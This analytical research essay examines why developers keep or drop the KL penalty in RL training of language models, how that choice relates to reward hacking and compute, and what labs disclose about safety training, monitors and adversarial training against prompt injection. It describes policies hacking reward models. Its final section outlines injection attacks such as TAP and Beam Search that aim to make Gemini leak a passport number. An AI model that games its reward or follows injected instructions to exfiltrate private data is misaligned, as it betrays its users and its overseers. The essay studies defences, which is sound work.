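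In *Correlated Proxies* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan instead penalize changes in occupancy, which is how often a policy encounters each situation and takes each action there. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of c in the situations that the reference policy encounters. Their guarantee has the form

true gain ≥ (1/c) [proxy gain − √((1 − c²) χ²)]

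with each gain measured in standard deviations of its own reward. Here χ² is the average, over the reference policy's situations and actions, of (μ/μ_ref − 1)², where μ and μ_ref are the two policies' occupancies. With c = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 4, the minimum is −0.25, so the policy may have become worse. This formula gives a developer a reason to limit χ² that the usual KL penalty lacks, though the correlation is hard to measure without access to the true reward.

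Laidlaw and colleagues compared the usual KL penalty with a penalty on the χ² divergence between occupancy measures. The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking better in tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a language model trained on human preferences.

For a single written response, the situation is just the prompt and the text so far, so the same reference pass provides everything the χ² penalty needs. But the estimate can be very noisy because it uses the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole response, without a logarithm to dampen extreme values.

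The situations an agent encounters also depend on its surroundings, such as files and web pages, so the policy's probabilities alone don't determine how often each situation will occur. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a discriminator, an extra network that learns to tell the policy's situations from the reference policy's. The developer has to keep training it as the policy changes, and needs rollouts from the reference policy. If the discriminator were as large as the policy and read equal amounts of text from both policies, training it would add 12N operations per token of the policy's rollouts, six times as many as the reference pass. A smaller discriminator would need fewer operations, and the developer could generate the reference rollouts once and reuse them.

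## What open training reports say about the KL penalty

Controlled experiments show what the KL penalty does, but not why developers use or omit it. Companies that release a model's parameters often publish a technical report on its training, and many of these reports since early 2025 mention the penalty. This evidence is observational, because each developer made one choice for one model and explained it afterwards, if at all.

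### Why developers removed it

The usual argument for removing the KL penalty appears in *DAPO*, a March 2025 report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on training a 32-billion-parameter model to solve competition mathematics. Preference training is supposed to adjust an assistant's behavior without changing the model much, so a penalty on change makes sense there. A model learning to write long chains of reasoning may have to move far from its starting point, and *DAPO* concludes, without mentioning compute, that it doesn't need the penalty.

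They also didn't test removing the KL penalty separately. Their main results add five other changes to plain GRPO one at a time, which together raise the score on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, from 30 to 50 percent.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the KL penalty in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a penalty strength of 0.001 in the first stage, then continued from the same checkpoint twice, once with that penalty and once without it. With the penalty, the policy's divergence from the reference model fell rapidly toward zero, and its AIME score stopped improving much. They therefore used no penalty for the models they released.

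This is good evidence against a fixed reference model, but weaker evidence against the penalty itself. The reference in the second stage was still the model from before the first stage, so the penalty pushed the policy to undo what it had just learned. Replacing the reference between stages would have removed that pressure, at least at first. The team also used GRPO's version of the penalty, whose faulty gradient may have made the pressure stronger.

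Xiaomi's *MiMo* (2025), also from May, says that removing the penalty "unleashes the full potential of the policy model" without making training unstable. It cites two earlier projects for this claim.

*Magistral* (June 2025), the French company Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, calls the compute needed to keep a reference model "unjustified". This is the clearest support from any well-funded developer for the view that compute overhead discourages use of the KL penalty. But the report adds in the same sentence that the policy diverges substantially under GRPO anyway. Even a small amount of compute is hard to justify for a penalty that doesn't keep the policy close to the reference model, so the two reasons can't be fully separated.

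Mistral gave no figure for the overhead, but its training system suggests that the extra time would have been modest. Training was asynchronous, and the machines that updated the policy were the bottleneck early on, when responses were short. Later, those machines could have run at least part of the reference pass while waiting for rollouts. A frozen copy of the smaller, 24-billion-parameter model would have taken 48 gigabytes of memory, which a large cluster can spread over many processors.

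All four developers kept another restraint, called clipping. Once an update has changed a token's probability by more than a set ratio, clipping removes the incentive to change it further in the same direction. The DAPO team set the limits at a 28 percent rise and a 20 percent fall. However, clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the current rollouts, not with the original model, so it slows the policy's drift from the original without limiting the total. A token with a one-in-a-million probability could become almost certain after about 56 batches of 28 percent increases, provided the policy sampled it often enough to learn from it.

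### Why others kept it

Like the DAPO team, DeepSeek observed that a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, but it kept the penalty, at a strength of 0.001. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps and said that the replacements balanced exploration against stability. R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, ran for 10,400 steps and so used about 26 reference models in turn.

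The reference pass was affordable at this scale. DeepSeek's software moved each model out of GPU memory when its part of the step was finished, so the reference model used none of it during the update. If the pass added 10 percent to each step, as the timings from Iso and colleagues suggest, it took about 13,000 of the 142,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1. It would have cost about $26,000 at the report's rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

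NVIDIA researchers kept a weaker KL penalty, with a strength of 0.0001, in a much longer run on a small model. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Up RL*). When scores fell or stopped improving, they reset both the reference model and the optimizer's running averages, so resetting the reference model may not fully explain the recovery that followed.

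They, too, compared training with and without the penalty, but they measured entropy, or how varied the policy's choices are. Without any countermeasure, entropy fell sharply early in training and the policy settled on a narrow range of answers. The penalty and DAPO's looser clipping each reduced this problem, and they used both in the final run.

NVIDIA's resets and its ten times weaker penalty are more likely explanations for why its result differed from Skywork's than the one Liu and colleagues gave. They argued that the case for removing the penalty often applies to models fresh from pretraining, whereas their own model could already reason. But Skywork also started from a model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and the penalty still limited that model's improvement.

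In December 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) described a corrected KL estimator and a penalty whose strength varied by domain. DeepSeek found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better in some domains, such as mathematics. It had also increased its post-training budget to more than 10 percent of the compute for pretraining. The reference model needed for the penalty uses more total compute in a bigger run, so a company worried about compute had more reason to drop the penalty than with R1. DeepSeek kept the penalty and said it relaxed it in mathematics to improve performance.

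Moonshot AI's 2025 reports on its Kimi k1.5 and Kimi K2 models describe a different version of the KL penalty. It penalizes divergence from the policy that generated the current rollouts, so the reference changes with every iteration. The training system can use that policy's probabilities without also keeping a copy of the original model. According to the K2 report, the purpose is stable learning.

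### How much protection the surviving penalties offer

The KL penalties that DeepSeek and NVIDIA used are probably too weak to prevent much reward hacking. In the earlier example, where the reference model produces a hack once in a million responses, the best policy hacks about 2 percent of the time at a strength of 0.1, but more than half the time below about 0.07. The strength used for R1 was about 70 times lower than 0.07, and NVIDIA's was about 700 times lower. At either strength, the best policy would hack almost every time, even if the reference model were never replaced.

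Real training doesn't reach this theoretical optimum, and the Skywork experiment shows that a strength of 0.001 can still restrain a policy. In that experiment, the policy could raise its reward only by solving more hard problems, which is slow. A hack that reliably earns the maximum reward pushes the policy to change much more strongly. A weak penalty may therefore slow learning on hard problems but do little to stop an easy hack.

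Liu and colleagues listed protection against "spurious reward signals" among the penalty's benefits, but the developers who kept the penalty mostly wanted steadier training and more exploration. Counting them as adopters of a safety measure would overstate how much safety influenced their decision.

### Reports from late 2025 and 2026

Omitting the KL penalty had become routine by the end of 2025. Zhipu AI's *GLM-4.5* (2025) excludes it from training on reasoning tasks without giving a reason. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes removal as "a common practice" that allows less restricted updates, and adds that it did not cause over-optimization or instability. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (June 2026) justifies the omission only as following recent practice.

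Zhipu's next report, *GLM-5* (2026), gives a reason, which is "to accelerate RL improvement". The same model's final training stage is hard to square with a concern about the compute for a reference model. GLM-5 went through several stages of training, and later stages can erode skills from earlier ones. To restore them, Zhipu used checkpoints from the earlier stages as teachers. The policy wrote responses, and each token received the score

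log[π_teacher(token) / π(token)]

where π_teacher and π are the probabilities that the teacher and the policy gave to the token. Averaged over the policy's own responses, this score is the negative of the KL divergence from the teacher. The final stage is therefore a KL penalty with no other reward to compete with it. A teacher has to process every response, just as a reference model would. Zhipu was willing to run this extra computation to recover lost abilities.

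DeepSeek used an even more demanding version for its V4 model, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). It compared the teacher and the policy over the whole vocabulary instead of only on the sampled tokens, because the sampled-token estimate is noisy and can make training unstable. To save memory, DeepSeek stored the output of the teacher's last layer and recomputed the probabilities from it. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an internal width of 4,096, this takes about an eighth of the space needed to store values for the whole vocabulary. So developers do put engineering work into compute-heavy KL calculations when they expect a better model.

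Small teams face a different problem, a shortage of memory. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics questions, says that the policy and the reference model together did not fit in the memory of two H100 processors, which typically totals 160 gigabytes. A 7-billion-parameter policy in training and its frozen copy would take about 126 gigabytes, leaving 34 for generating responses and storing intermediate results. Moving the reference model to ordinary system memory between phases, as DeepSeek did, might have solved the problem, but it takes extra time and more complicated software.

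### Software defaults

Many smaller teams start from a public training library, and its default settings can determine whether they use a KL penalty. TRL, a widely used library from Hugging Face, lowered the penalty's default strength for GRPO from 0.04 to zero in 2025. According to its documentation, the reference model is not loaded at that setting, which saves memory and speeds up training. But the documentation's stated reason for the new default is that studies found the penalty inessential.

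Another popular library, verl, also leaves the penalty off by default, although its guide to GRPO recommends turning it on. The DAPO team and NVIDIA both used verl and made opposite choices, so experienced teams evidently don't just accept the default.

Less experienced teams may leave the KL penalty at its default setting. *DeepTool* (2026), a paper on teaching models to use software tools, includes the penalty in its training formula but lists its strength as 0.0. Its formula and setting names closely resemble those in TRL's documentation. The team may have considered the penalty and rejected it, or may never have changed the default.

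### The reasons by type

The last column of the table lists only evidence that the developers offered along with their reason.

| Developer or report | Date | Choice | Stated reason | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-R1* | January 2025 | Kept, with regular replacement of the reference | Balance of exploration and stability | None |
| ByteDance and Tsinghua, *DAPO* | March 2025 | Removed | Long reasoning moves the model far from its start | None |
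| Xiaomi, *MiMo* | May 2025 | Removed | Frees the policy to improve | Earlier projects |
| Skywork AI, He and colleagues | May 2025 | Removed | Pulled the policy back and stalled progress | One pair of runs |
| Mistral, *Magistral* | June 2025 | Removed | Policy diverges anyway, so the compute is unjustified | None |
| NVIDIA, Liu and colleagues | July 2025 | Kept, with resets | Exploration and stability | Entropy with and without it |
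| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Kept, with a new reference each iteration | Stable learning | None |
| Zhipu AI, *GLM-4.5* | August 2025 | Removed | None | None |
| Allen Institute for AI, *Olmo 3* | December 2025 | Removed | Common practice and freer updates | Earlier reports |
| DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | Kept, with strength set by domain | Stability, and better results in each domain | Trials mentioned without figures |
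| Zhipu AI, *GLM-5* | February 2026 | Removed | Faster improvement | None |
| *Aryabhata 2* | May 2026 | Removed | Not enough memory | None |
| *DeepTool* | May 2026 | Set to zero | None | None |
| *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* | June 2026 | Removed | Recent practice | Earlier papers |

Ten of the fourteen reports describe training without the KL penalty. Five say the policy would learn better or faster without it, or had to move too far from the reference model for the penalty to be useful. Two cite compute or memory, one cites only recent practice, and two give no reason. Of the teams that cited compute or memory, one had only two processors, and the other, Mistral, also thought the penalty was ineffective.

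Zhipu wanted to "accelerate" improvement, which probably means having the model learn more per step but could also include making each step take less time. Counting this as a compute reason would raise the total to three of ten.

### Copied recipes and missing trials

These ten decisions weren't independent. *Olmo 3* cites DAPO and GLM-4.5 for removing the KL penalty, though DAPO had not tested the removal separately and GLM-4.5 had given no reason for it. The June 2026 paper on key factors also cites DAPO, and Mistral said it built on earlier work that adapted GRPO to reasoning. A few early choices and one pair of Skywork runs therefore account for more of the current practice than the count of ten suggests.

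Compute could have influenced the early choices without appearing in the reports. A developer may first drop the reference model because it is inconvenient, see no harm, and later describe the change as a way to free the policy. Dropping the penalty also removes a setting to tune and simplifies the software, and developers may not think either is worth mentioning. But companies have no obvious reason to hide a compute motive, since saying that a method wastes compute isn't embarrassing and the reports discuss efficiency at length elsewhere.

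Published reports are also likely to leave out failed trials. If a run collapsed without the penalty and the developer put it back, the report might list only the final penalty strength. Reports cover models good enough to release, so they omit teams that dropped the penalty and never recovered. Both gaps would make removing the penalty look safer than it is.

The biggest limitation is that nearly all of these decisions concern tasks with checkable answers. The DAPO team chose a rule-based reward because policies often exploit reward models, and they dropped the penalty in the same recipe. Their choice is weak evidence about training on human preferences, where the proxy reward is easier to exploit. Zhipu used reward models to train its GLM models for general conversation, but its reports mention removing the penalty only for reasoning and don't specify whether the conversational stage kept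 it.

### Did anyone measure reward hacking?

None of these reports compares reward hacking with and without the penalty under the same reward. Several describe hacking or related failures, some in runs with the penalty and some in runs without it.

DeepSeek plotted a case where the score from its helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The KL penalty was apparently in place, since the second stage of R1's training kept most settings from the first. DeepSeek responded by using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps. NVIDIA's model, also trained with a KL penalty, began repeating its answers without stopping, and Liu and colleagues corrected this by changing the reward.

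The Skywork team found a failure in one experiment without a KL penalty, even though a program checked every answer. They ignored responses that ran past the length limit, so that the policy wouldn't lose reward for unfinished work. Accuracy on the finished responses rose, but more responses ran over the limit and overall accuracy fell. The team called this a form of reward hacking and went back to penalizing unfinished responses. A KL penalty might have slowed the change, but they didn't test this in that experiment.

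Zhipu came closest to checking for reward hacking over a long run. While training GLM-4.5 to follow instructions, it tracked a separate benchmark alongside the reward, and both rose with no clear evidence of hacking up to about 1,000 steps. Zhipu credited this to a reward that combined fixed rules, a trained reward model and a model that critiques responses. Without a second run that differed only in the KL penalty, nobody can tell whether the penalty would have made a difference.

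Such a test would need two runs with the same reward and a separate judge to score both policies. At full size, the second run would double the compute, whereas a reference pass adds only about 10 percent. A developer would therefore use more compute testing whether the penalty is necessary than keeping it. The test is more practical on a smaller model, which Zhipu already used for its published comparisons of other training choices in GLM-4.5.

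## Training reports on simpler rewards and cheaper preference training

The KL penalty is one part of a larger training recipe. OpenAI described the standard version in its InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It uses a policy, a reward model, a reference model and a critic, which predicts the reward to make the updates less noisy. Later developers also dropped the reward model, the critic or the fresh rollouts, and some of these changes affected protection against reward hacking.

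### An expensive regularizer that OpenAI kept

OpenAI used the KL penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model, and added a second regularizer for a different reason. PPO had lowered the model's scores on public language tests, so the team mixed ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. The policy maximized

E[R(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x))] + γ E[log π(x)]

where π_SFT is the model after supervised fine-tuning, the last average is over pretraining text, and γ sets how much that text counts. This adds 6N operations for each token of pretraining text, three times what the reference model needs for each token of a rollout.

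*Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) lists the compute OpenAI reported for its largest models. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of work at 10¹⁵ operations per second), PPO with pretraining updates took 60, and pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. The PPO stage used about 12 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, but only 1.6 percent as much as pretraining. Adding the pretraining updates reduced the drops in performance on public tests without making people like the responses less, though some drops remained, including on translation. OpenAI made this version the standard InstructGPT.

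OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, even for a policy of 175 billion, because this "saves a lot of compute" and because training reward models at the larger size was sometimes unstable. Adding four more 6-billion-parameter reward models to form an ensemble would have increased the compute needed to update the largest policy by less than 5 percent.

### From PPO to direct preference optimization

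Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of responses that people or another model have already compared. Under a KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β). Solving this for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + C(x)

where C(x) depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so C(x) cancels. If *y₊* is the preferred response and *y₋* the rejected one, the loss is

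−log σ(β log[π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)])

The policy therefore acts as its own reward model. DPO keeps the reference model and the strength parameter β, but needs no separate reward model, critic or rollouts. The table shows the number of operations per token, assuming all models are the same size.

| Work | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the response | 2N | none |
| Reward model | 2N | none |
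| Reference model | 2N | 2N |
| Critic's prediction | 2N | none |
| Updating the policy | 6N | 6N |
| Updating the critic | 6N | none |
| Total | 20N | 8N |

Each DPO example contains two responses, so it takes 16N FLOPs per token of response length, where N is the parameter count. This is not much less than the 20N for one PPO rollout. DPO saves proportionally more memory. With 7-billion-parameter models, it needs about 126 gigabytes, while PPO needs about 252 for its two models in training and two frozen ones.

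DPO also reduces the overhead of the reference model. It trains on a fixed set of responses, so a developer can run the reference model over them once, store the probabilities and then unload the model. The Allen Institute for AI did this for its largest DPO runs in *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on openly documented post-training. PPO can't reuse stored probabilities because every batch contains new responses.

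The measured savings are much larger than the operation count suggests. In one comparison by the Tulu 3 team, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used 14 times as many machine-hours (56 against 4). Slow generation explains part of the gap. If each operation takes 13 times as long during generation, as in the run that Iso and colleagues timed, a PPO rollout should take nearly three times as long as a DPO pair. The rest may come from idle processors, less efficient software or different numbers of examples.

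An earlier comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), also found a large gap. With 13-billion-parameter models, PPO took three days and its reward model another 10 hours, while DPO took 9 hours. If all the runs used the same number of processors, PPO and its reward model together used about nine times as much compute as DPO. The extra compute had some benefit, though, because the study's best model was trained using PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

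DPO still takes more compute than plain supervised training. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimates that on one processor, DPO takes 32.6 hours and supervised fine-tuning takes 11.0. That ratio of about 3.0 is close to the 2.7 given by the operation counts, which are 16N for DPO and 6N for supervised fine-tuning.

### Why Meta and the Allen Institute chose DPO

Meta tried PPO for Llama 3 but chose DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. Either advantage would have been enough reason to choose DPO, so Meta's decision doesn't show that compute was a barrier to using PPO.

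The Tulu 3 team gave compute more weight. PPO's average scores were similar to DPO's but slightly lower, and the team thought more compute or tuning might raise them. They had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it. They considered DPO more economical because their resources were limited and they had no easy way to tell a good reward model from a bad one. They also expected to repeat preference training many times while testing different data, which multiplied the savings.

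But the same team used PPO for a later stage with rule-based rewards. The PPO run took 520 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 80 for the final DPO run. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the PPO run took almost 11,800 GPU-hours. The team had enough compute to run PPO, with its critic and reference model, when it expected a better result.

DeepSeek made a similar choice when it dropped the critic. *DeepSeek-R1* describes GRPO as more practical than PPO because a critic adds memory and computation, and because PPO needed careful tuning to match GRPO's results. Removing the critic saves 8N operations per token and the memory for a second model in training. DeepSeek kept the reference model, whose removal would have saved only another 2N. DeepSeek cited compute as a reason for dropping the critic, but the critic was not a safety measure.

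### What DPO loses without fresh rollouts

PPO applies its KL penalty to responses the policy currently generates. DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on the stored responses, so it can miss changes elsewhere. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses. The reference model produces the first two half the time each and never produces the third. The only training pair ranks the first response above the second. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities *a* and *b*, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which is lowest whenever *b* is zero. A policy that produces the first response 10 percent of the time and the third 90 percent of the time therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though nobody has judged the third response. PPO rules this out because the KL penalty is infinite for a response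 that the reference model never produces.

In practice, DPO starts from the reference model and usually stops well before such an extreme. In a small simulation with eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one unjudged response from 0.11 to 0.23.

Xu and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on preference data that ranked safety above helpfulness. Separate models judged the results, with helpfulness measured relative to an existing model.

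| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| General supervised fine-tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| Then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| With extra fine-tuning on safe responses before DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Two rounds of DPO with new responses | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Four rounds of DPO with new responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO instead of DPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

DPO did badly at first because the model's own responses differed greatly from those in the preference data. Extra fine-tuning on safe responses from that data narrowed the mismatch. Generating new responses from the model and labeling them with a reward model raised the safety rate to PPO's level, but the model remained much less helpful than the one trained with PPO. PPO also did much better on competitive programming problems, solving 22.4 percent, compared with 3.2 percent for repeated DPO and none for ordinary DPO.

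The models date from 2023, and tuning DPO as carefully as PPO might narrow the gap. Still, the safety results suggest that DPO's lack of rollouts matters more than its lack of a reward model, and that developers can restore much of the protection by generating new responses between rounds. Four DPO runs of the length the Tulu 3 team measured would take 16 machine-hours, plus time for generation and labeling, so this approach could keep much of the compute saving.

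Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds, collecting new human comparisons in each and using mainly the latest ones for DPO. It still generated responses and used a reward model, but outside the DPO stage. For each prompt, the latest policy generated 10 to 30 responses, and the reward model picked the best one for supervised fine-tuning.

### From learned rewards to rules

DeepSeek gave both a safety reason and a compute reason for using rule-based rewards instead of a reward model in R1's reasoning training. It said that policies hack neural reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining those models takes substantial compute and complicates the training process.

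Using rules instead of a learned reward model directly saved a modest amount of compute. A reward model as large as the policy would add roughly 10 percent to each step, about the same as a reference model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with only rule-based rewards in 101,000 GPU-hours, so a learned reward might have added about 10,000 GPU-hours, or $20,000 at the report's rental price. Checking answers also takes time because programs have to run against their test cases, but DeepSeek ran these checks while other parts of the step were in progress.

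The rules also could not detect that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which takes almost no compute to calculate. DeepSeek kept this reward even though it slightly lowered performance on code in a test with a smaller model.

DeepSeek went back to learned rewards for general requests. It trained a safety reward model on 106,000 responses labeled safe or unsafe, and this model scored the reasoning as well as the final answer. It trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, judged each pair four times with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek discarded close calls and balanced the lengths of the responses. The policy still learned to hack the helpfulness model. DeepSeek wrote that scaling up reinforcement learning remains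 an open problem for tasks, such as writing, that lack a reliable reward.

Other teams have emphasized accuracy more than compute. In the Tulu 3 experiments, adding a reward model's score to a correctness check made the results noisier, and the check alone gave better scores on school mathematics. JetBrains used only checkable tasks in reinforcement learning for its Mellum 2 model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that this avoids a separate reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

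A correct rule removes one opportunity for reward hacking, but it doesn't protect behavior it doesn't measure. After the rule-based stage, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model's average score rose from 64.4 to 64.8, but its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The 70-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 89.0 to 88.3. Both drops were small, and both runs used a KL penalty. In the team's earlier experiments, a weaker penalty usually led to lower average scores across its tests, even though the reward came from rules.

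### Retraining the reward model

When the policy drifts away from the reward model's training data, the most direct fix is to collect comparisons of the new responses and train the reward model on them. The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy away from the reward model's errors without correcting them.

The reward models in *Helping or Herding?* exaggerated people's slight preference for longer summaries. If people had found the resulting summaries too long, new comparisons would have trained the reward models to score such summaries lower. A KL penalty can only slow the growth in length, and it also slows useful changes.

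The InstructGPT paper describes a cycle in which developers repeatedly collect comparisons on the current best policy, train a new reward model and then train a new policy. In practice, most of OpenAI's comparisons came from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning, and some came from PPO policies. During each PPO run, the reward model stayed fixed and the KL penalty limited how far the policy could exploit it.

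Labeling was probably a larger obstacle than compute. OpenAI's reward-model data covered 33,000 prompts, and its contractors ranked four to nine responses for each prompt they labeled. Repeating this during a run would mean pausing training while people compared new responses. A reference model needs no new labels and can be used on every batch.

The training itself takes little compute, even for a very large reward model. DeepSeek's helpfulness model had the same architecture as R1 and made one pass through 66,000 pairs, with at most 8,192 tokens per sequence. If each response in a pair was a separate sequence, that is at most 1.1 billion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.8 million GPU-hours. At that speed, 1.1 billion tokens would have taken about 200 GPU-hours, or 0.14 percent of R1's 147,000.

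Retraining for long reasoning would take more compute, about 820 GPU-hours for the same number of pairs at 32,768 tokens per response. Ten retrainings would add 5 or 6 percent to R1's total, not counting the compute to generate and judge new responses. DeepSeek's concern about resources is reasonable, but the added complexity looks like the stronger objection. The team would have to decide when to stop the run, check that the new reward model was better, and adjust to a change in the scale of its scores.

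Retraining the reward model can take a larger share of total compute when the model is smaller. The final 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 reward model took 72 GPU-hours to train, or 14 percent of the 520 used for the later reinforcement-learning run. If the reference model for a KL penalty added 10 percent to that run, or 52 GPU-hours, retraining the reward model once would take somewhat more compute than that, and retraining it five times would take about seven times as much. The KL penalty therefore saves compute mainly when the reward model would otherwise need frequent retraining.

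Meta's six training rounds for Llama 3 show that a well-funded developer will pay for reward model updates when they fit its training schedule. In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, including comparisons of the latest models' responses. This corrected the reward model between training runs rather than during them. The new comparisons also gave Meta data for improving the policy, so the spending went toward capability as well as protection against reward model errors.

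### From ensembles to averaged reward models

Published reports show that large developers average the weights of reward models. For Llama 3, Meta averaged models from experiments with different data or settings at the reward-model, supervised fine-tuning and DPO stages. The models came from existing experiments, so averaging them needed little extra training. Meta did not describe the averaging as a safety measure or explain why it preferred it to a full ensemble.

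Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (March 2025) describes reinforcement learning with averaged reward models trained on human feedback, along with rewards from running code and checking mathematical answers. It cites WARM, which Ramé and colleagues had tested against reward hacking. Google said it aimed to improve abilities such as mathematics, coding and following instructions while minimizing harmful behavior. The report gives no figure for the compute saved.

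Google may have chosen averaging to save compute, to get better scores, or both. Either way, averaging removed the warning that disagreement between reward models provides. The next generation's report, *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Veličković and colleagues, 2026), gives compute efficiency as a design aim. That aim would favor an averaged reward model over a full ensemble, but it doesn't show that Google still uses either.

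A separate judge model can give some warning of reward hacking. For the first Gemma models, Google used a high-capacity model to compare the policy's responses with those of baseline models. *Gemma* (2024) reports that these comparisons helped to choose training settings and reduce reward hacking. A developer can run such a judge on a small sample of responses every few hundred steps, so even a judge much larger than the policy adds little to the total compute.

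## What closed laboratories disclose about the cost of safety training

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their strongest models private and publish much less about training than DeepSeek or the Allen Institute does. Their main safety documents are system cards, reports that accompany a new model and mostly cover how it behaved in tests. Outsiders therefore have only indirect evidence of which regularizers these companies use and how much compute those regularizers add to training.

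### What the companies publish

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages, about one of which covers model training. Most of the rest covers tests for dangerous capabilities and loss of control. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, lists human feedback, training on written principles and training of character traits, but does not report the compute used for any of them.

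OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) goes a little further. It describes better reward models that detect unsafe behavior, training for honesty, and more training on situations where a model could damage outside systems. It doesn't give a compute figure for this work either.

Most of these methods change the training data or the reward, so they need no extra pass per training step. If 5 percent of the prompts in a reinforcement-learning run target safety, they take roughly 5 percent of the compute, and the developer can adjust that share. A company that trains this way has no per-step overhead to report, which may be part of why none appears in the disclosures.

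The companies do publish the compute overhead of safeguards that run alongside a model. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors (running a model without updating it). Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which review the model's reasoning and actions. For models above a set capability level, OpenAI requires this monitoring in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools.

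By the timings from Iso and colleagues, monitoring that takes 20 percent as much processor time as generation would add about 14 percent to a step's total, compared with about 10 percent for the reference model used in a KL penalty. OpenAI's runs surely differ from this 8-billion-parameter experiment, and monitoring detects bad behavior without training it away. But a company that accepts this overhead on its reinforcement learning is unlikely to reject a KL penalty on compute alone.

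Anthropic has published a comparable figure for jailbreak filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained separate models to screen prompts and responses, which added 23.7 percent to inference compute. A 2026 follow-up paper described a two-stage system in which a light first check sent only suspicious exchanges to a heavier one. This system used about a fortieth of the compute of a single large classifier reading every exchange. Anthropic evidently thought the overhead worth reducing, but it did not drop the method.

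### Finding attacks first and training on them later

Standard adversarial training searches for a new attack before every update. For prompt injection, Google and OpenAI both describe running the search outside the training step, with an automated attacker collecting successful attacks that developers add to a later round of training.

The saving comes from reuse. If finding one attack takes S operations, training on an example takes T, and each attack appears in R training examples, the compute per example is

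S/R + T

In one of Google's tests, an attack called TAP, in which a language model proposes many rewrites and discards the weak ones, took 2,700 queries to the target model. At 2N operations per token, that is 5,400N, or 900 times an ordinary update of 6N. If a developer pastes the finished attack into 1,000 different conversations, the search adds only 5.4N per example. (This ignores the attacking model's own work and the slowness of generation.)

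*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google researchers trained Gemini 2.5 to resist these attacks. They wrote a large set of conversations in which the model reads emails, documents or calendar entries containing private details. They ran three kinds of attack and used the results to seed a fourth, which produced many thousands of successful injections. For each injection, they generated a safe response by adding a warning to the prompt, and used a classifier to remove any response that still followed the attacker. They then trained the model to give the safe responses without the warning. They also used the attacks in reinforcement learning, which doesn't need prepared responses.

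They tested the result with new attacks built specifically against Gemini 2.5. The attacker tried to make the model send out a passport number through either an email tool that appeared in the training data or a calendar tool that didn't. The Actor Critic attack is written in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds strings of arbitrary tokens.

| Attack | Tool | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
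|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor Critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam Search | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from 89 to 42 percent. Shi and colleagues call this a reduction of about 47 percent, but it is a drop of 47 percentage points, or about 53 percent in relative terms. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because the two models differ in many other ways and there is no version of Gemini 2.5 trained without the adversarial data to compare with.

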